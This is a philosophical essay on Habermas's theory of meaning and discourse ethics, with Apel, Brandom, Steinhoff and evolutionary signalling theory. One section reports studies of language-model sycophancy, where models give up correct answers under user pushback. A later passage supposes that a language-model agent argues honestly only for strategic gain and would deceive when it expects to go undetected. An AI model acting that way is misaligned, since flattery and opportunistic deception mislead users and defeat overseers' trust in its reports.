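If nobody can understand an argument without judging it, a chatbot that withdraws an answer only because the user is annoyed has not understood the user's argument. Habermas holds something close to this premise. After he gave up his 1981 proof of the parasitism thesis, he defended the priority of communicative speech with a theory of meaning in which understanding an utterance involves the reasons for it.

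### From truth to acceptability

Many philosophers explain the meaning of a statement by its truth conditions. Someone understands "It is raining in Bergen" if he knows what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true, even if he doesn't know whether it is true. This explanation works badly for "Please stop smoking", which is neither true nor false. The request is fulfilled if the hearer stops smoking, but so is a command to stop smoking, so knowing what would fulfil the utterance doesn't tell him whether it is a request or a command.

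Habermas therefore proposes that a hearer understands an utterance when he knows what would make it acceptable. This generalises the philosopher Michael Dummett's proposal about assertions. The hearer must know what would fulfil the utterance or make it true, and also what could entitle the speaker to say it. Habermas works through a promise, a flight attendant's instruction, a confession and a prediction, roughly as follows.

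| Utterance | What would fulfil it or make it true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to come round tomorrow" | The speaker comes round | Grounds for treating her word as binding |
| "I direct you to stop smoking" | The passenger puts out his cigarette | A safety rule that applies and is justified |
| "I confess that I find your actions loathsome" | The speaker feels loathing | Later conduct that fits the confession |
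| "Rain will spoil the holiday" | Rain spoils the holiday | Evidence, such as a forecast |

To understand an utterance, a hearer needs to know the kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it, but not her actual reasons. This takes very little knowledge for a plain report of something in view, but a great deal for a physicist's explanation or a court's ruling in a complicated case, where a listener who knows every word may still not follow. Habermas concludes that nobody can sharply separate knowing a language from knowing about the world.

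### A witchcraft trial and a telephone fraud

On the theory as described so far, a hearer must know which reasons would count. Habermas also argues that she must assess whether the reasons are good and, more strongly, that she must take a stand on them herself. Two readers who do not want to reach agreement with anyone are useful test cases for these claims.

A historian reads the record of a seventeenth-century trial in which a farmer testifies that his neighbour bewitched his cow. He gives as his reasons that she muttered at him when he refused her some milk, and that the cow died that night. In another case, a fraudster telephones a retired teacher, says he is from her bank, and asks her to move her savings to a "safe account". She refuses because the bank has told her that it never makes such calls.

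Both readers have to know what counts as a reason. If the historian didn't know that the court treated a quarrel followed by a misfortune as evidence, she would wonder why the farmer keeps talking about milk. The fraudster can't get round the bank's warning unless he sees that the teacher is offering it as her reason for refusing.

The historian and the fraudster also have to assess reasons, at least by the standards of the people they are interpreting. The historian needs to know whether the farmer's story weighed more with the court than a rumour and less than a confession, but she doesn't need to ask whether curses kill cattle. The fraudster has to estimate how much weight the teacher gives the warning. He also benefits from checking whether the warning is accurate, because if banks never make such calls, he would do better to pose as a policeman.

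Each reader will probably also form a personal view. The historian thinks the neighbour was innocent. The fraudster thinks the teacher is quite right to refuse, but he keeps this opinion to himself and looks for another way to get the money. A reader can therefore take a stand privately without giving the speaker an honest answer, and understanding doesn't seem to require such an answer.

### Can a reader abstain?

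The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated much of Habermas's work, objected that an interpreter can leave the question of validity open. Habermas replied in 1985 that reasons differ from other objects of interpretation, because a reader can follow an argument only by reworking it with her own sense of what supports what. He added that abstaining is itself a position she takes for reasons, and that it usually means she has stopped interpreting too early.

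For example, he argues that modern readers don't know exactly in what sense Aristotle meant his physics to "explain" natural processes until they can see how its framework relates to Newton's. Similarly, readers understand a myth only when they can say why the people who told it had good reasons to trust that kind of explanation.

This is persuasive about following an argument, since a reader to whom no step even seems to support the next has only a list of sentences. But the historian can judge that a death after a quarrel was some evidence of a curse *for people who believed in curses*, without judging whether that belief was true. The rest of the reply makes the strong claim trivially true, because if agreeing, disagreeing and suspending judgment all count as taking a stand, no reader could fail to take one. A juror can also follow two expert witnesses closely and understand both without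 being able to choose between them.

The German philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach thought that the approach overemphasized argument. He granted that people can defend any rational act or statement with reasons afterwards, but denied that this means it had the form of an argument to begin with. People are also rational when they test their beliefs against reality, learn from mistakes or choose suitable means. His objection prompted Habermas to concede in 1996 that reason has three roots.

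Schnädelbach directed his criticism at the theory of rationality, but it also affects the theory of meaning. A fraudster might try out opening lines on hundreds of people and keep the ones that work, without asking why they work. He could reliably tell what hearers accept but would understand very little about their reasons. That might be enough until a hearer raised an objection he had never met.

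### Coffee, theatre tickets and an open window

Steinhoff rejects even the modest claim that a hearer must know what kinds of reasons would count. He argues that broad kinds of reasons fit almost any utterance. He illustrates this with an imagined quiz in which the contestant must guess a speech act from the clue that moral reasons and conventions could support it.

If the kinds of reasons are narrow, a hearer can understand an utterance without knowing them. In Steinhoff's example, a secretary refuses the boss's request for coffee, believing that only a clause in an employment contract could justify it. During the argument that follows, the secretary comes to accept that general custom justifies it too. But the secretary understood the request all along, and refused it because of that understanding.

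Even knowing a speaker's exact reasons may not be enough to understand an utterance. A caller to a theatre can say "I would like to know if there are tickets", "Are there tickets?" or "Please tell me if there are tickets." The same reasons support all three, namely that the caller is polite and that the staff are there to inform people. Steinhoff nevertheless counts the three utterances as different speech acts.

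Finally, he finds a circularity. To know whether "Close the window!" is a command or a request, the hearer must know which reasons would support it, but those reasons depend on whether it is a command or a request.

The circularity objection is the least troubling of these. A chess piece is a bishop because of how it may move, but players recognise it by its shape. Similarly, a hearer can recognise a command by the speaker's tone or position and then know what would justify it. The other examples do show that understanding an utterance takes more than knowing the reasons that bear on it. Habermas's formula, "We understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable", is therefore too strong if it is meant as a complete definition. It still states a necessary condition, since someone with no idea what could be said for or against a request for coffee has not grasped that it is a request.

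### What would restrain the fraudster

Knowing what counts as a reason and judging how good it is only help a fraudster deceive people. If the theory of meaning is to limit a purely strategic speaker, it must do so by requiring him to take a stand himself.

Even that demand would achieve little for claims to truth. Once the caller accepts that banks never make such calls, he changes his story. A claim to rightness, such as the teacher's claim that he has no right to her savings, could restrain him. But he would have to accept it, not just understand it, and accepting it would have to give him some motive to leave the money alone. Habermas himself writes that moral insight has no effect on real life unless a form of life supports it, since those who argue about norms have set their own motives aside. So the only one of the three claims that could restrain a strategic speaker is also the least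 plausible as an account of understanding, and it would need help from upbringing or character.

### Brandom's two sets of books

Robert Brandom ties meaning to reasons at least as closely as Habermas does, but without making agreement the aim. In his theory, inferentialism, the content of a claim consists of what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. When the farmer says that his neighbour bewitched the cow, he commits himself to the claim that it did not die of old age. He may or may not be *entitled* to that commitment. If the court decides that he is, others may use his claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and if someone challenges him, he has to defend it.

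Listeners keep score of these commitments, and according to Brandom's *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, they keep two records. One lists what the speaker takes himself to be committed to, and the other lists what the listener thinks he is really committed to. Suppose another witness at the trial swears that a child is possessed. In the first record, the historian writes that he believes this. If she thinks the child had epilepsy, she writes in the second that he mistook an epileptic fit for possession.

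She has to use her own beliefs to fill in the second set, so Brandom gives some support to the idea that understanding people involves judging what they say. But the fraudster can also keep both sets on the teacher, recording what she believes about her bank and what is true of it, without ever giving her an honest answer.

Habermas and Brandom argued over this in the *European Journal of Philosophy* in 2000. Habermas suspected that Brandom had made knowledge too passive, a matter of taking in facts that already exist in the world. Brandom replied that people often have to experiment to discover facts that already held independently of them. He added that he explains the authority of facts by a social practice in which people treat some of their claims as answerable to how things are.

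Habermas complained that Brandom's hearer is a mere observer. Brandom called this "on the whole a fair characterization". He pointed out that his players do challenge one another, but agreed that he had attached no importance to face-to-face talk aimed at a shared understanding.

That concession does little harm to Brandom's position but more to Habermas's. If scorekeeping is enough for grasping what people mean, then knowing a language doesn't give speakers a willingness to reach agreement, which they bring to the conversation themselves. Habermas can still say that a hearer who never answers loses the chance to have his mistakes corrected. The historian can't ask the witness what he meant, so some entries in her score will remain guesses.

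### Do language models fit the theory?

Inferentialism is an obviously appealing way to explain language models, because they learn how sentences bear on one another from text alone. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that it suits the models better than its rivals do. A theory based on speakers' intentions requires us to settle first whether a model has any, and they think one based on truth conditions would make the models' sentences meaningless, which seems wrong. Brandom starts from the roles sentences play in reasoning, so he can leave open whether models have minds. Arai and Tsugawa admit that his norms are hard to reconcile with systems that compute over long lists of numbers.

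Their argument covers the inferences better than it covers commitment and entitlement. To bring in norms, Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on the stage of post-training in which people compare answers. In the usual method, developers train a second model to give each answer a score, *r*, by minimising

−ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

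The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13.

The formula includes which answer a rater preferred but not why, so a rater who was convinced by an argument has the same effect as one who was flattered. A consensus of this kind isn't agreement for reasons in Habermas's sense. It also fits poorly with Brandom's view that speakers commit themselves to what really follows from their words, regardless of what anyone thinks follows.

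### Reasons or approval?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A model may change its answer under pushback without being sycophantic, because even an unsupported "I think that's wrong" can be evidence of an error.

Suppose a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and that users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Of 100 such answers, users object to 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is 16 in 28, or 57%. The model should keep its answer but become much less confident in it.

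*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with this kind of calculation. A model chose between two answers, for example about a city's latitude. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. The models gave contradicting advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. They were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was still visible, although seeing it gave them no new reason to believe it. The models had no user to please, so some of what looks like flattery may be a general overreaction to contradiction.

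In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then, as the user, argued against each answer, whether it was right or wrong. They varied the support for these rebuttals. Some only contradicted the model, while others claimed expertise, gave an explanation or added a citation with an abstract. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to an incorrect one in 15%.

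These figures are shares of all cases, so they depend on how many of the first answers were wrong as well as on any preference for the truth. Comparing the kinds of rebuttal is more informative. Bare contradiction was the most effective at moving models to correct answers, and citations were the most effective at moving them to incorrect ones. The models evidently responded to whether a rebuttal looked well supported, but were much worse at detecting worthless support.

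Models can also produce worthless support themselves. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered competition problems so that the statements to be proved were false. The best model they tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. In some of those cases it may simply have failed to spot the error, and stronger mathematical models have appeared since.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) came closest to separating judgment from deference in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They gave models two conflicting answers, either side by side for assessment or with one presented as a user's reply to the model's own answer. The models endorsed the user's answer more often when it came as a reply. They were also more likely to give way when the user provided detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism did, even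 when the casual feedback offered no justification.

The side-by-side comparison suggests that these models could often assess an argument that they failed to resist in conversation. The fraudster's words also differ from his judgment, but he is trying to get the teacher's savings. This experiment does not show that the models agreed in order to achieve anything.

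## Are the norms of argument inescapable?

The telephone fraudster can understand the teacher's reasons without taking on any obligation to her. But if he argues with her, he offers reasons of his own and invites her to judge them. Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel thought that anyone who argues this way accepts certain norms, whether or not he admits it. They hoped to use these norms against sceptics who deny that morality has any rational basis. Apel called the method transcendental pragmatics. "Transcendental" is Immanuel Kant's word for an inquiry into what makes something possible, and pragmatics is the study of language in use.

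### Convincing a man who isn't in the room

Suppose a university department head says of a colleague, "I convinced him by excluding him from the discussion." To convince someone is to get him to accept a claim by giving him reasons he can weigh. Exclusion kept the colleague from weighing the reasons, so if he accepted the claim, something else must have caused him to.

The method is to look for clashes of this kind. The philosopher takes a proposed rule, for instance that the other person may reply, and imagines an arguer who denies it. If the denial is a performative contradiction, the fault Habermas also found in Foucault, the rule counts as one that arguers presuppose. The department head would commit such a contradiction if he told his colleague, "Let me convince you of this, and no reply of yours will count."

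The example depends largely on the word "convinced", since someone can coherently admit, "I got my way by excluding him from the discussion." The example therefore shows what convincing someone involves, but not that anyone has to convince people instead of outmanoeuvring them.

"I convinced the others by excluding him" is also harder to fault, since the others may have carefully weighed every reason they heard. Habermas (1998) answers in *Communicative Ethics* that whoever claims something is true takes on an obligation to defend it against all future objections. These include the absent colleague's, so there is good reason to find out what he would have said. But a written note of his objections might serve just as well as his presence, so the obligation isn't yet a reason to respect his right to attend.

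Habermas borrowed a sample list of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Under these rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights. Habermas adds rules of logic and a rule that speakers assert only what they believe.

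### Apel's bid for certainty

Apel wanted to show that such norms are beyond doubt, although the German philosopher Hans Albert had argued that no principle is. Albert reasoned that anyone who tries to justify everything must give reasons for reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at some principle without defending it. He called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

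In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), Apel replies that the trilemma rests on the assumption that justifying a principle always means deriving it from something else. He grants that nobody can derive the norms of argument without circularity, because every derivation is itself an argument and relies on them. But he takes this circularity as a sign that the norms are unavoidable. Anyone who disputes them has to use them, and Apel argues that recognizing this is sufficient justification for the norms, which he calls final justification.

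His examples of self-defeating statements all begin with "I hereby assert". One speaker asserts that he doesn't exist. Another asserts as true something he says no one can expect agreement on, even in principle. A third asserts that he has no obligation to recognise all possible partners in argument as having equal rights.

The examples get weaker as they go on. The man who denies his own existence refutes himself by speaking. But a Victorian doctor could have argued in earnest to his colleagues that women had no place in scientific debate. He would have been wrong, though he would not have contradicted himself by asserting it. Apel needs the example about equal rights most, because he wants to draw moral norms directly from the conditions of argument, and it is the only one of the three with moral content.

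### A computer that vouches for itself

Steinhoff, who sides with Albert, asks how Apel knows that "nobody can deny this without self-contradiction" is the right test for final justification, and how he knows that a particular norm passes it.

Steinhoff says that if Apel uses the test to justify itself, he is like someone who argues that a computer is infallible because it answered "yes" when asked if it was. People can also make mistakes in applying the test, because they have to put into words what they were doing when they argued, and Apel admits that they can describe this wrongly. Steinhoff concludes that Apel fails to distinguish whether a norm is a condition of all argument from whether a philosopher can be mistaken in thinking that it is.

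This seems decisive against certainty, but the norms could still be real. Steinhoff then attacks the norms with an example from Wolfgang Kuhlmann, a follower of Apel. Kuhlmann imagines someone who argues that the rules of argumentation do not hold for him. Kuhlmann says the speaker follows those rules in arguing, and so refutes himself. But Kuhlmann's rules include a ban on self-contradiction. If the speaker has contradicted himself and still produced an argument, people can argue while breaking the rules. If he has not produced an argument, he hasn't contradicted himself by arguing.

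Kuhlmann can still claim that arguers must recognise the rules even when they break them. Steinhoff replies that a person can argue without approving of the rules, just as a person can turn on a radio without approving of it. Whether a particular speaker recognises the rules is a question of fact, as Albert had said.

Steinhoff is right that someone can break a rule in a single argument and still be arguing. The norms of argument could still be rules of the practice as a whole, just as the ban on handling the ball is a rule of football even though a footballer who handles it unseen is still playing. But football's rules don't bind people who don't play, and they don't govern how players treat each other after the match.

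### Habermas asks for less

According to Christoph Lumer, a German philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas himself attempted a final justification in a draft of his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, then dropped it. In the published version, a performative contradiction helps a philosopher identify the rules of argument but does not justify them.

Habermas looks for these rules by reconstructing what competent speakers already know in practice. Like a linguist's grammar, the result is a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls the approach "weakly transcendental" because Habermas still looks for what a practice requires but no longer claims that his findings are necessary or certain.

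In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), Thomas McCarthy adds that a universal claim need not be infallible. Physicists, for example, often make universal claims that could turn out to be wrong. He also shifts the burden of proof to the opponents of universal norms, asking how they can know, before any research, that there are none.

Inescapability now has a more modest meaning. Habermas assumes that people in all cultures argue, at least informally, and that no other practice serves the same purpose. Two villages that disagree about a boundary can fight, draw lots or bargain, but they can't find out which village is right by doing so. An example of another practice that lets people find this out would refute his assumption.

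### From rules of argument to moral norms

Habermas's theory of morality has two principles.

- **The discourse principle (D).** Only those norms are valid to which everyone affected could agree as a participant in discourse.
- **The universalisation principle (U).** A norm is valid if and only if everyone affected could freely and jointly accept the effects that general observance of it is likely to have on each person's interests and values.

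By 1992 Habermas applied D to norms of every kind, including laws, and reserved U for moral norms. Both resemble Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as laws for everybody. A person can apply Kant's test alone, but Habermas wants the people affected by a norm to apply it together, because each of them knows best how the norm would look from their own position.

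Apel distinguishes this from bargaining with an example. Two criminal gangs may find that they share a higher goal, selling drugs undisturbed, and agree on rules that serve it. The deal succeeds as a strategic settlement because each gang gains, but it fails under D and U because it comes at the expense of people who had no say, such as the neighbours of the houses where the gangs sell.

Habermas bases his argument for U on four assumptions that he says every arguer must make: nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, all have an equal chance to contribute, everyone means what they say, and nobody is under coercion. He adds a general idea of what it is to justify a norm, which D expresses. If everyone affected takes part on equal terms, he argues, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome. If there is no deception or coercion, nothing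 except reasons can affect it. So if a norm survives such a discussion, everybody could accept it in view of its effects on each of them.

The weak step is the move from an equal chance to speak to equal weight for interests. Suppose the landowners and tenants of a dry valley discuss who may draw water in a drought. Nobody lies or makes threats, and the tenants explain that their crops will die. The landowners listen, but they sincerely believe that whoever dug the wells has first claim on the water, whatever happens to anyone else. They answer every point and do not change their minds. They have followed the rules of argument without giving the tenants' interests equal weight.

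Habermas can say that the landowners' rule is invalid because the tenants reject it. But that follows from D, which the landowners would dispute. In their view, a property right holds whether or not the people it excludes agree to it. Steinhoff similarly observes that believers who look to God's commands, and defenders of natural rights, argue about morality without accepting U. The moral content seems to come from the idea that a norm needs the agreement of everyone it affects, which the rules of argument alone do not supply.

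Few philosophers on either side think the derivation succeeds. Habermas later presented U as the hypothesis that best explains how people judge norms impartially, and supported it with a theory of how societies modernise. He had hoped that deriving U from argument, which people everywhere practise, would dispel the suspicion that it reflects European prejudice. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that his theory of modernisation treats European modernity as the more advanced stage of a learning process, and so relies on the assumption he meant to avoid.

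Another objection, from the philosopher Christopher McMahon, is that Habermas gives every dissenter too much power. Habermas holds that when people agree to ban dumping waste in a river, their agreement helps to make the ban valid, whereas their agreement that the river is polluted is at most a sign that it is. According to McMahon, this means that anyone who rejects the ban removes its validity, and nobody can tell them they are mistaken. Habermas's defenders can reply that under D, validity depends on what people *could* agree to, so stubborn dissent doesn't count. But then somebody has to judge which dissent is stubborn, and Mouffe expects power to influence that sort of decision.

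### Benhabib's repair and Wellmer's distinction

Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who was at first broadly sympathetic to discourse ethics, thinks that U is redundant. She proposes keeping D and supporting it with two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. On her version, the landowners have failed to respect the tenants as people to whom they owe a justification, but they have not contradicted themselves.

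This seems the better theory of the valley, but it gives up Habermas's aim of starting from premises that even a moral sceptic has to grant when he argues. A sceptic can refuse universal respect without inconsistency, so Benhabib can tell him that he is wrong but not that he has refuted himself.

The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, a former assistant of Habermas's, explained why rules of argument are unlikely to yield moral duties. Under those rules, a person who wants to know the truth must not suppress a good argument, whoever makes it. A chemist who ignores a rival's sound objection is therefore irrational even if the rival is a scoundrel. But moral duties concern people, regardless of the quality of their arguments, so a nurse has duties to a man with dementia who can no longer argue for anything.

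Wellmer's distinction also applies to the rule that everyone may take part. The landowners want accurate beliefs, so they would be foolish to ignore what a tenant knows about the depth of the wells. But wanting accurate beliefs gives them no reason to share the water.

### After the discussion ends

Habermas largely accepts the limit that Wellmer describes. In his later account, equal rights to speak and the duty to be truthful are rules for exchanging arguments, and they don't directly govern how people treat each other outside argument. A moral obligation comes only from a particular norm put forward and justified in discussion.

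Two brothers might argue about their mother's care and agree that they ought to share the cost. A month later, the elder stops paying. If he never intended to pay, he broke the rule of sincerity during the argument. Sincere agreement to a norm therefore carries some commitment to later conduct, which narrows the gap between arguing and acting a little. But if he meant it at the time and later decided to spend the money on a holiday, he broke no rule of argument. Habermas grants that other motives may outweigh such a man's bad conscience. The hope of salvation once gave religious believers a stronger motive, and Habermas thinks that nothing secular has replaced it.

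Apel denies that the norms of argument belong to a special activity that people can leave behind. He holds that only argument can settle whether a disputed claim is justified, including claims about business, war or family life. Someone who asks whether ethics is binding is already asking for an answer supported by reasons. Apel is right that the conclusion of an argument can apply to life outside it, as a court's ruling applies outside the courtroom. But a court can enforce its rulings, while Apel can rely only on the arguer's willingness to act on what he has accepted.

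Apel also concedes that people with responsibilities cannot act as if everyone were arguing in good faith. Two disarmament negotiators may both sincerely accept discourse ethics. But each has a country to protect and cannot be sure of the other, so each keeps some weapons in reserve. Apel regards this tension between ethical and strategic reason as permanent.

### The sceptic who says nothing

A sceptic about the norms of argument commits a performative contradiction only if he argues, because arguing presupposes the norms he rejects. If he sees where the argument is going, he can decline to argue and so avoid the contradiction.

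In 1983 Habermas answered the sceptic who refuses to argue by looking at how he lives. The sceptic still greets his neighbours, makes appointments and resents insults. In doing so he keeps making claims and accepting or rejecting other people's. He learned to be a person in such exchanges, and Habermas thinks he keeps his sense of who he is only by continuing them. In his view, the sceptic cannot leave communicative action for good except through suicide or severe mental illness.

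According to McCarthy's introduction, the idea behind this reply is that children become individuals by being drawn into relationships in which others recognise them and expect recognition in return. Because their identities depend on these relationships, people are vulnerable to a special kind of injury from one another. Moral rules protect both the individuals and the relationships.

The reply is plausible about total withdrawal, since few people could stop dealing honestly with everyone and remain well. But a sceptic about universal morality need not withdraw that far. A member of one of Apel's gangs may be frank and loyal with his family and partners, yet give no reasons to the people whose street he has taken over. Habermas admits that obligations rooted in everyday communication do not by themselves extend beyond the family, the tribe, the city or the nation. He relies on argument,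 which is open to anyone with a relevant contribution, to extend them further, but the gangster refuses to argue with outsiders.

The reply also gives the sceptic an odd reason to stay in conversation, which is that leaving would damage him. A purely strategic agent could accept that and stay for his own good, without thinking that he owed anyone the truth.

### An agent that argues when it pays

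Apel describes such an agent using the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's picture of human beings as wolves to one another. The wolf wants everyone to obey the law because he is safer if they do. He signs the social contract with what Apel calls a "criminal reservation", meaning that he will break it when he can do so unpunished. He then enjoys the benefits of a lawful society as well as whatever he gains by breaking the contract. Apel says that calculated self-interest can never, in principle, give him a reason to give up the reservation.

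Apel means this as an objection to theories that base morality on self-interest, but it is just as much a problem for his own. The wolf argues well, and with apparent sincerity, whenever he expects to gain by it. He would contradict himself if he announced during a discussion that he would drop the rules once they stopped benefiting him. But he never states this policy, so it cannot conflict with an act of assertion. An onlooker who knew of it could call him insincere, but would be judging him by a norm he has never accepted.

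Apel could extend his argument to the wolf's private thoughts. Apel holds that people can think validly only if they share meaning and truth with others, so even a solitary thinker relies on an ideal community that could check his reasoning. Perhaps the wolf does need to ask himself what a well-informed critic would say about his plans. But Wellmer's distinction limits what follows from this, since the telephone fraudster also had to weigh the teacher's reasons, and doing so only helped him deceive her.

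Habermas's reply to the silent sceptic is harder to defend when the sceptic is a language-model agent. Alexy's rule admits every subject who can speak and act, without requiring that the subject be human, so a model that met this description would have a right to take part. But the reply rests on what a person would lose by withdrawing from communication, and a month without use leaves a model's weights unchanged. Training on human text and on people's judgments of its answers does form a model's character through a kind of communication. It does not obviously give the model an identity that depends on continued recognition by others, and without that dependence Habermas's warning about self-destruction does not apply.

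Such an agent still needs other speakers to believe its messages, but this gives it only a strategic reason to argue honestly. It no longer has that reason whenever it can expect to get away with deception.

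## Did communication begin as manipulation or as cooperation?

Apel modelled his strategic arguer on Hobbes's wolves. Biologists have had a similar argument about real animals. Some describe signals as a way to share information, others as a way for one animal to control another. The dispute matters for Habermas's claim that communicative speech is the original mode, because one could read it as the historical claim that people first used words to cooperate and only later learned to exploit each other's trust.

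### Signals as a way to control others

Many students of animal behaviour once assumed that signals evolved because they helped both parties, or even the whole species. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs objected that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it to survive and reproduce, whatever its effect on others. They therefore expected signallers to try to make receivers act in the signallers' interest. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, list Dawkins and Krebs's definition, which says that communication occurs when a sender acts on a receiver's senses in a way that changes the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage, and selection seems to have produced the sender's act. Dawkins and Krebs thought any shared information was likely to be false and suggested abandoning the idea of information, as Searcy and Nowicki (2005)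 recount in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*.

An animal can manipulate another in this sense without intending to. A nestling that begs more loudly than its hunger warrants manipulates its parents if such begging got its ancestors more food, even if it has no idea what its parents believe. Searcy and Nowicki also define deception without requiring intent. On their definition, a signaller deceives a receiver when the receiver responds in a way that would suit some state of affairs, that state of affairs doesn't hold, and the signaller benefits. Habermas's strategic action is narrower, since it involves an actor who pursues an end by influencing someone.

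The weakness of the 1978 account is that receivers evolve too. If a signal gave receivers nothing useful on average, selection would favour those that ignored it. Signallers would then gain nothing from it, and the signal would disappear. So a lasting signal must be what biologists call "honest on average", meaning that receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it. A bird can benefit from heeding alarm calls that are mostly false, because it loses only a few seconds of feeding if it flees and may be killed if it stays. It is like a hearer who gains far more from a true message than she loses from a false one.

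Krebs and Dawkins revised their account in 1984 by giving receivers a more active part. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains the revision with the example of a dog that bares its teeth before attacking. Other dogs benefit from noticing this, which Krebs and Dawkins call mind-reading, and running away. Once they react to bared teeth, a dog that doesn't intend to fight can bare its teeth to scare them off. Receivers then become more sceptical, signallers add growls and bristling hair, and the resulting arms race produces signals that take more and more effort. Where both sides want the same outcome, Krebs and Dawkins expected quiet signals that take little effort, which they called "conspiratorial whispers".

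The dog's bluff works because bared teeth were already a reliable sign of a coming bite. Dogs originally bared their teeth only as part of getting ready to bite, not to tell other dogs anything. In this account, manipulation exploits a reliable clue, which need not have been a communicative act.

Noble tested the idea of an arms race with mathematical models and computer simulations. In his simplest model, a signaller knows whether, for example, food is present, and the receiver can respond or do nothing. Signalling evolved only when both sides gained from it, and signallers then used the signals that took the least effort, so no arms race began. A second model, which allowed signals of any strength, partly supported Krebs and Dawkins, because signals took less effort as the two sides' interests came closer together.

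### Honey, feathers and a striped face

Shared interests are the simplest reason for a signal to be honest. In Mozambique, wild birds called greater honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people subdue the bees with smoke and cut the nest open for honey, and the birds eat the wax. Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, played recordings to the birds. Compared with other sounds of similar loudness, the special call that local honey-hunters use raised the chance of being guided from about 33% to 66% and the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%.

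The birds are reliable too. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) reports that in 2018 honeyguides led people to something other than bees on 4 of 108 occasions, three times to a snake and once to a dead mammal. Two of the researchers saw no such case in roughly 350 other guided hunts over ten years. The researchers think the birds probably misremembered a location, which Searcy and Nowicki would call an error because the bird gains nothing by it. Some African honey-hunting peoples believe the bird is punishing a person who failed to leave it any wax, but the detours were no more common after unrewarded hunts.

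When interests conflict, the burden of producing a signal may keep it honest. A peahen benefits from mating with a healthy male, but a sickly male benefits if she thinks he is healthy. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's long train is trustworthy *because* it is a burden, since surviving with such a handicap tests a male's quality. Other biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signalling is stable if signals burden low-quality males more than high-quality ones.

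Suppose a train of size *s* adds 4√*s* to any male's reproductive success, but its burden subtracts *s* if he is healthy and 2*s* if he is sickly. A healthy male's net gain, 4√*s* − *s*, is greatest at *s* = 4, where he gains 8 and loses 4, leaving him 4. A sickly male does best at *s* = 1, where he gains 4 and loses 2. If he grew a train of size 4 to pass as healthy, he would gain 8 and lose 8, leaving him nothing. Each male grows the train that gives him the largest net gain, so peahens can tell healthy males from sickly ones by the size of their trains.

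Later critics accept this reasoning but deny that it supports Zahavi. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, point out that Zahavi thought signals evolve because they are wasteful, whereas the males in Grafen's model waste nothing. Each male stops growing his train when a longer one would harm him more than it helped him. In 1977 Zahavi had published a different idea, that males adjust their signals to what their condition allows. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model fits this idea, and that researchers have confused the two ideas ever since.

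Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already shown that animals can signal honestly without losing any fitness. In their simplest example, an animal loses nothing by signalling any quality up to its true one, but dies if it exaggerates, so every animal signals honestly. Similarly, the sickly peacock doesn't exaggerate because a longer train would reduce its fitness further. Measuring how much fitness honest animals lose by signalling therefore can't show why they are honest.

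The peacock may be a poor example of a handicap. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) cites research which found that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. The second finding alone doesn't show that the train is no burden, since healthier males might both grow longer trains and fly better. But together the findings make it hard to call the train a handicap.

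Receivers can also deter exaggeration by punishing it. In one cooperative fish species, the shade of a horizontal stripe on the face is a signal. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017) reports an experiment that altered the stripes so that they no longer matched the fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much, so the other fish punished understatement as well as exaggeration.

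Lachmann and colleagues use a similar contrast to predict where signals that take few resources to produce will occur. A sparrow's dark bib takes almost no resources to grow and advertises fighting ability, which a rival can test by starting a fight, but a peahen can't test a male's genes before she mates with him. They therefore expect such signals to be common where interests coincide or where receivers can check the message and punish a cheat.

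Human speech fits this prediction, because a lie is no harder to utter than the truth. If people can detect and punish liars, they can trust each other's words even when their interests conflict and the words' meanings are arbitrary. Habermas's warranty might work partly in this way, since a speaker who can't make good on it loses credibility. But the threat of losing credibility would motivate a purely strategic speaker just as much as a sincere one.

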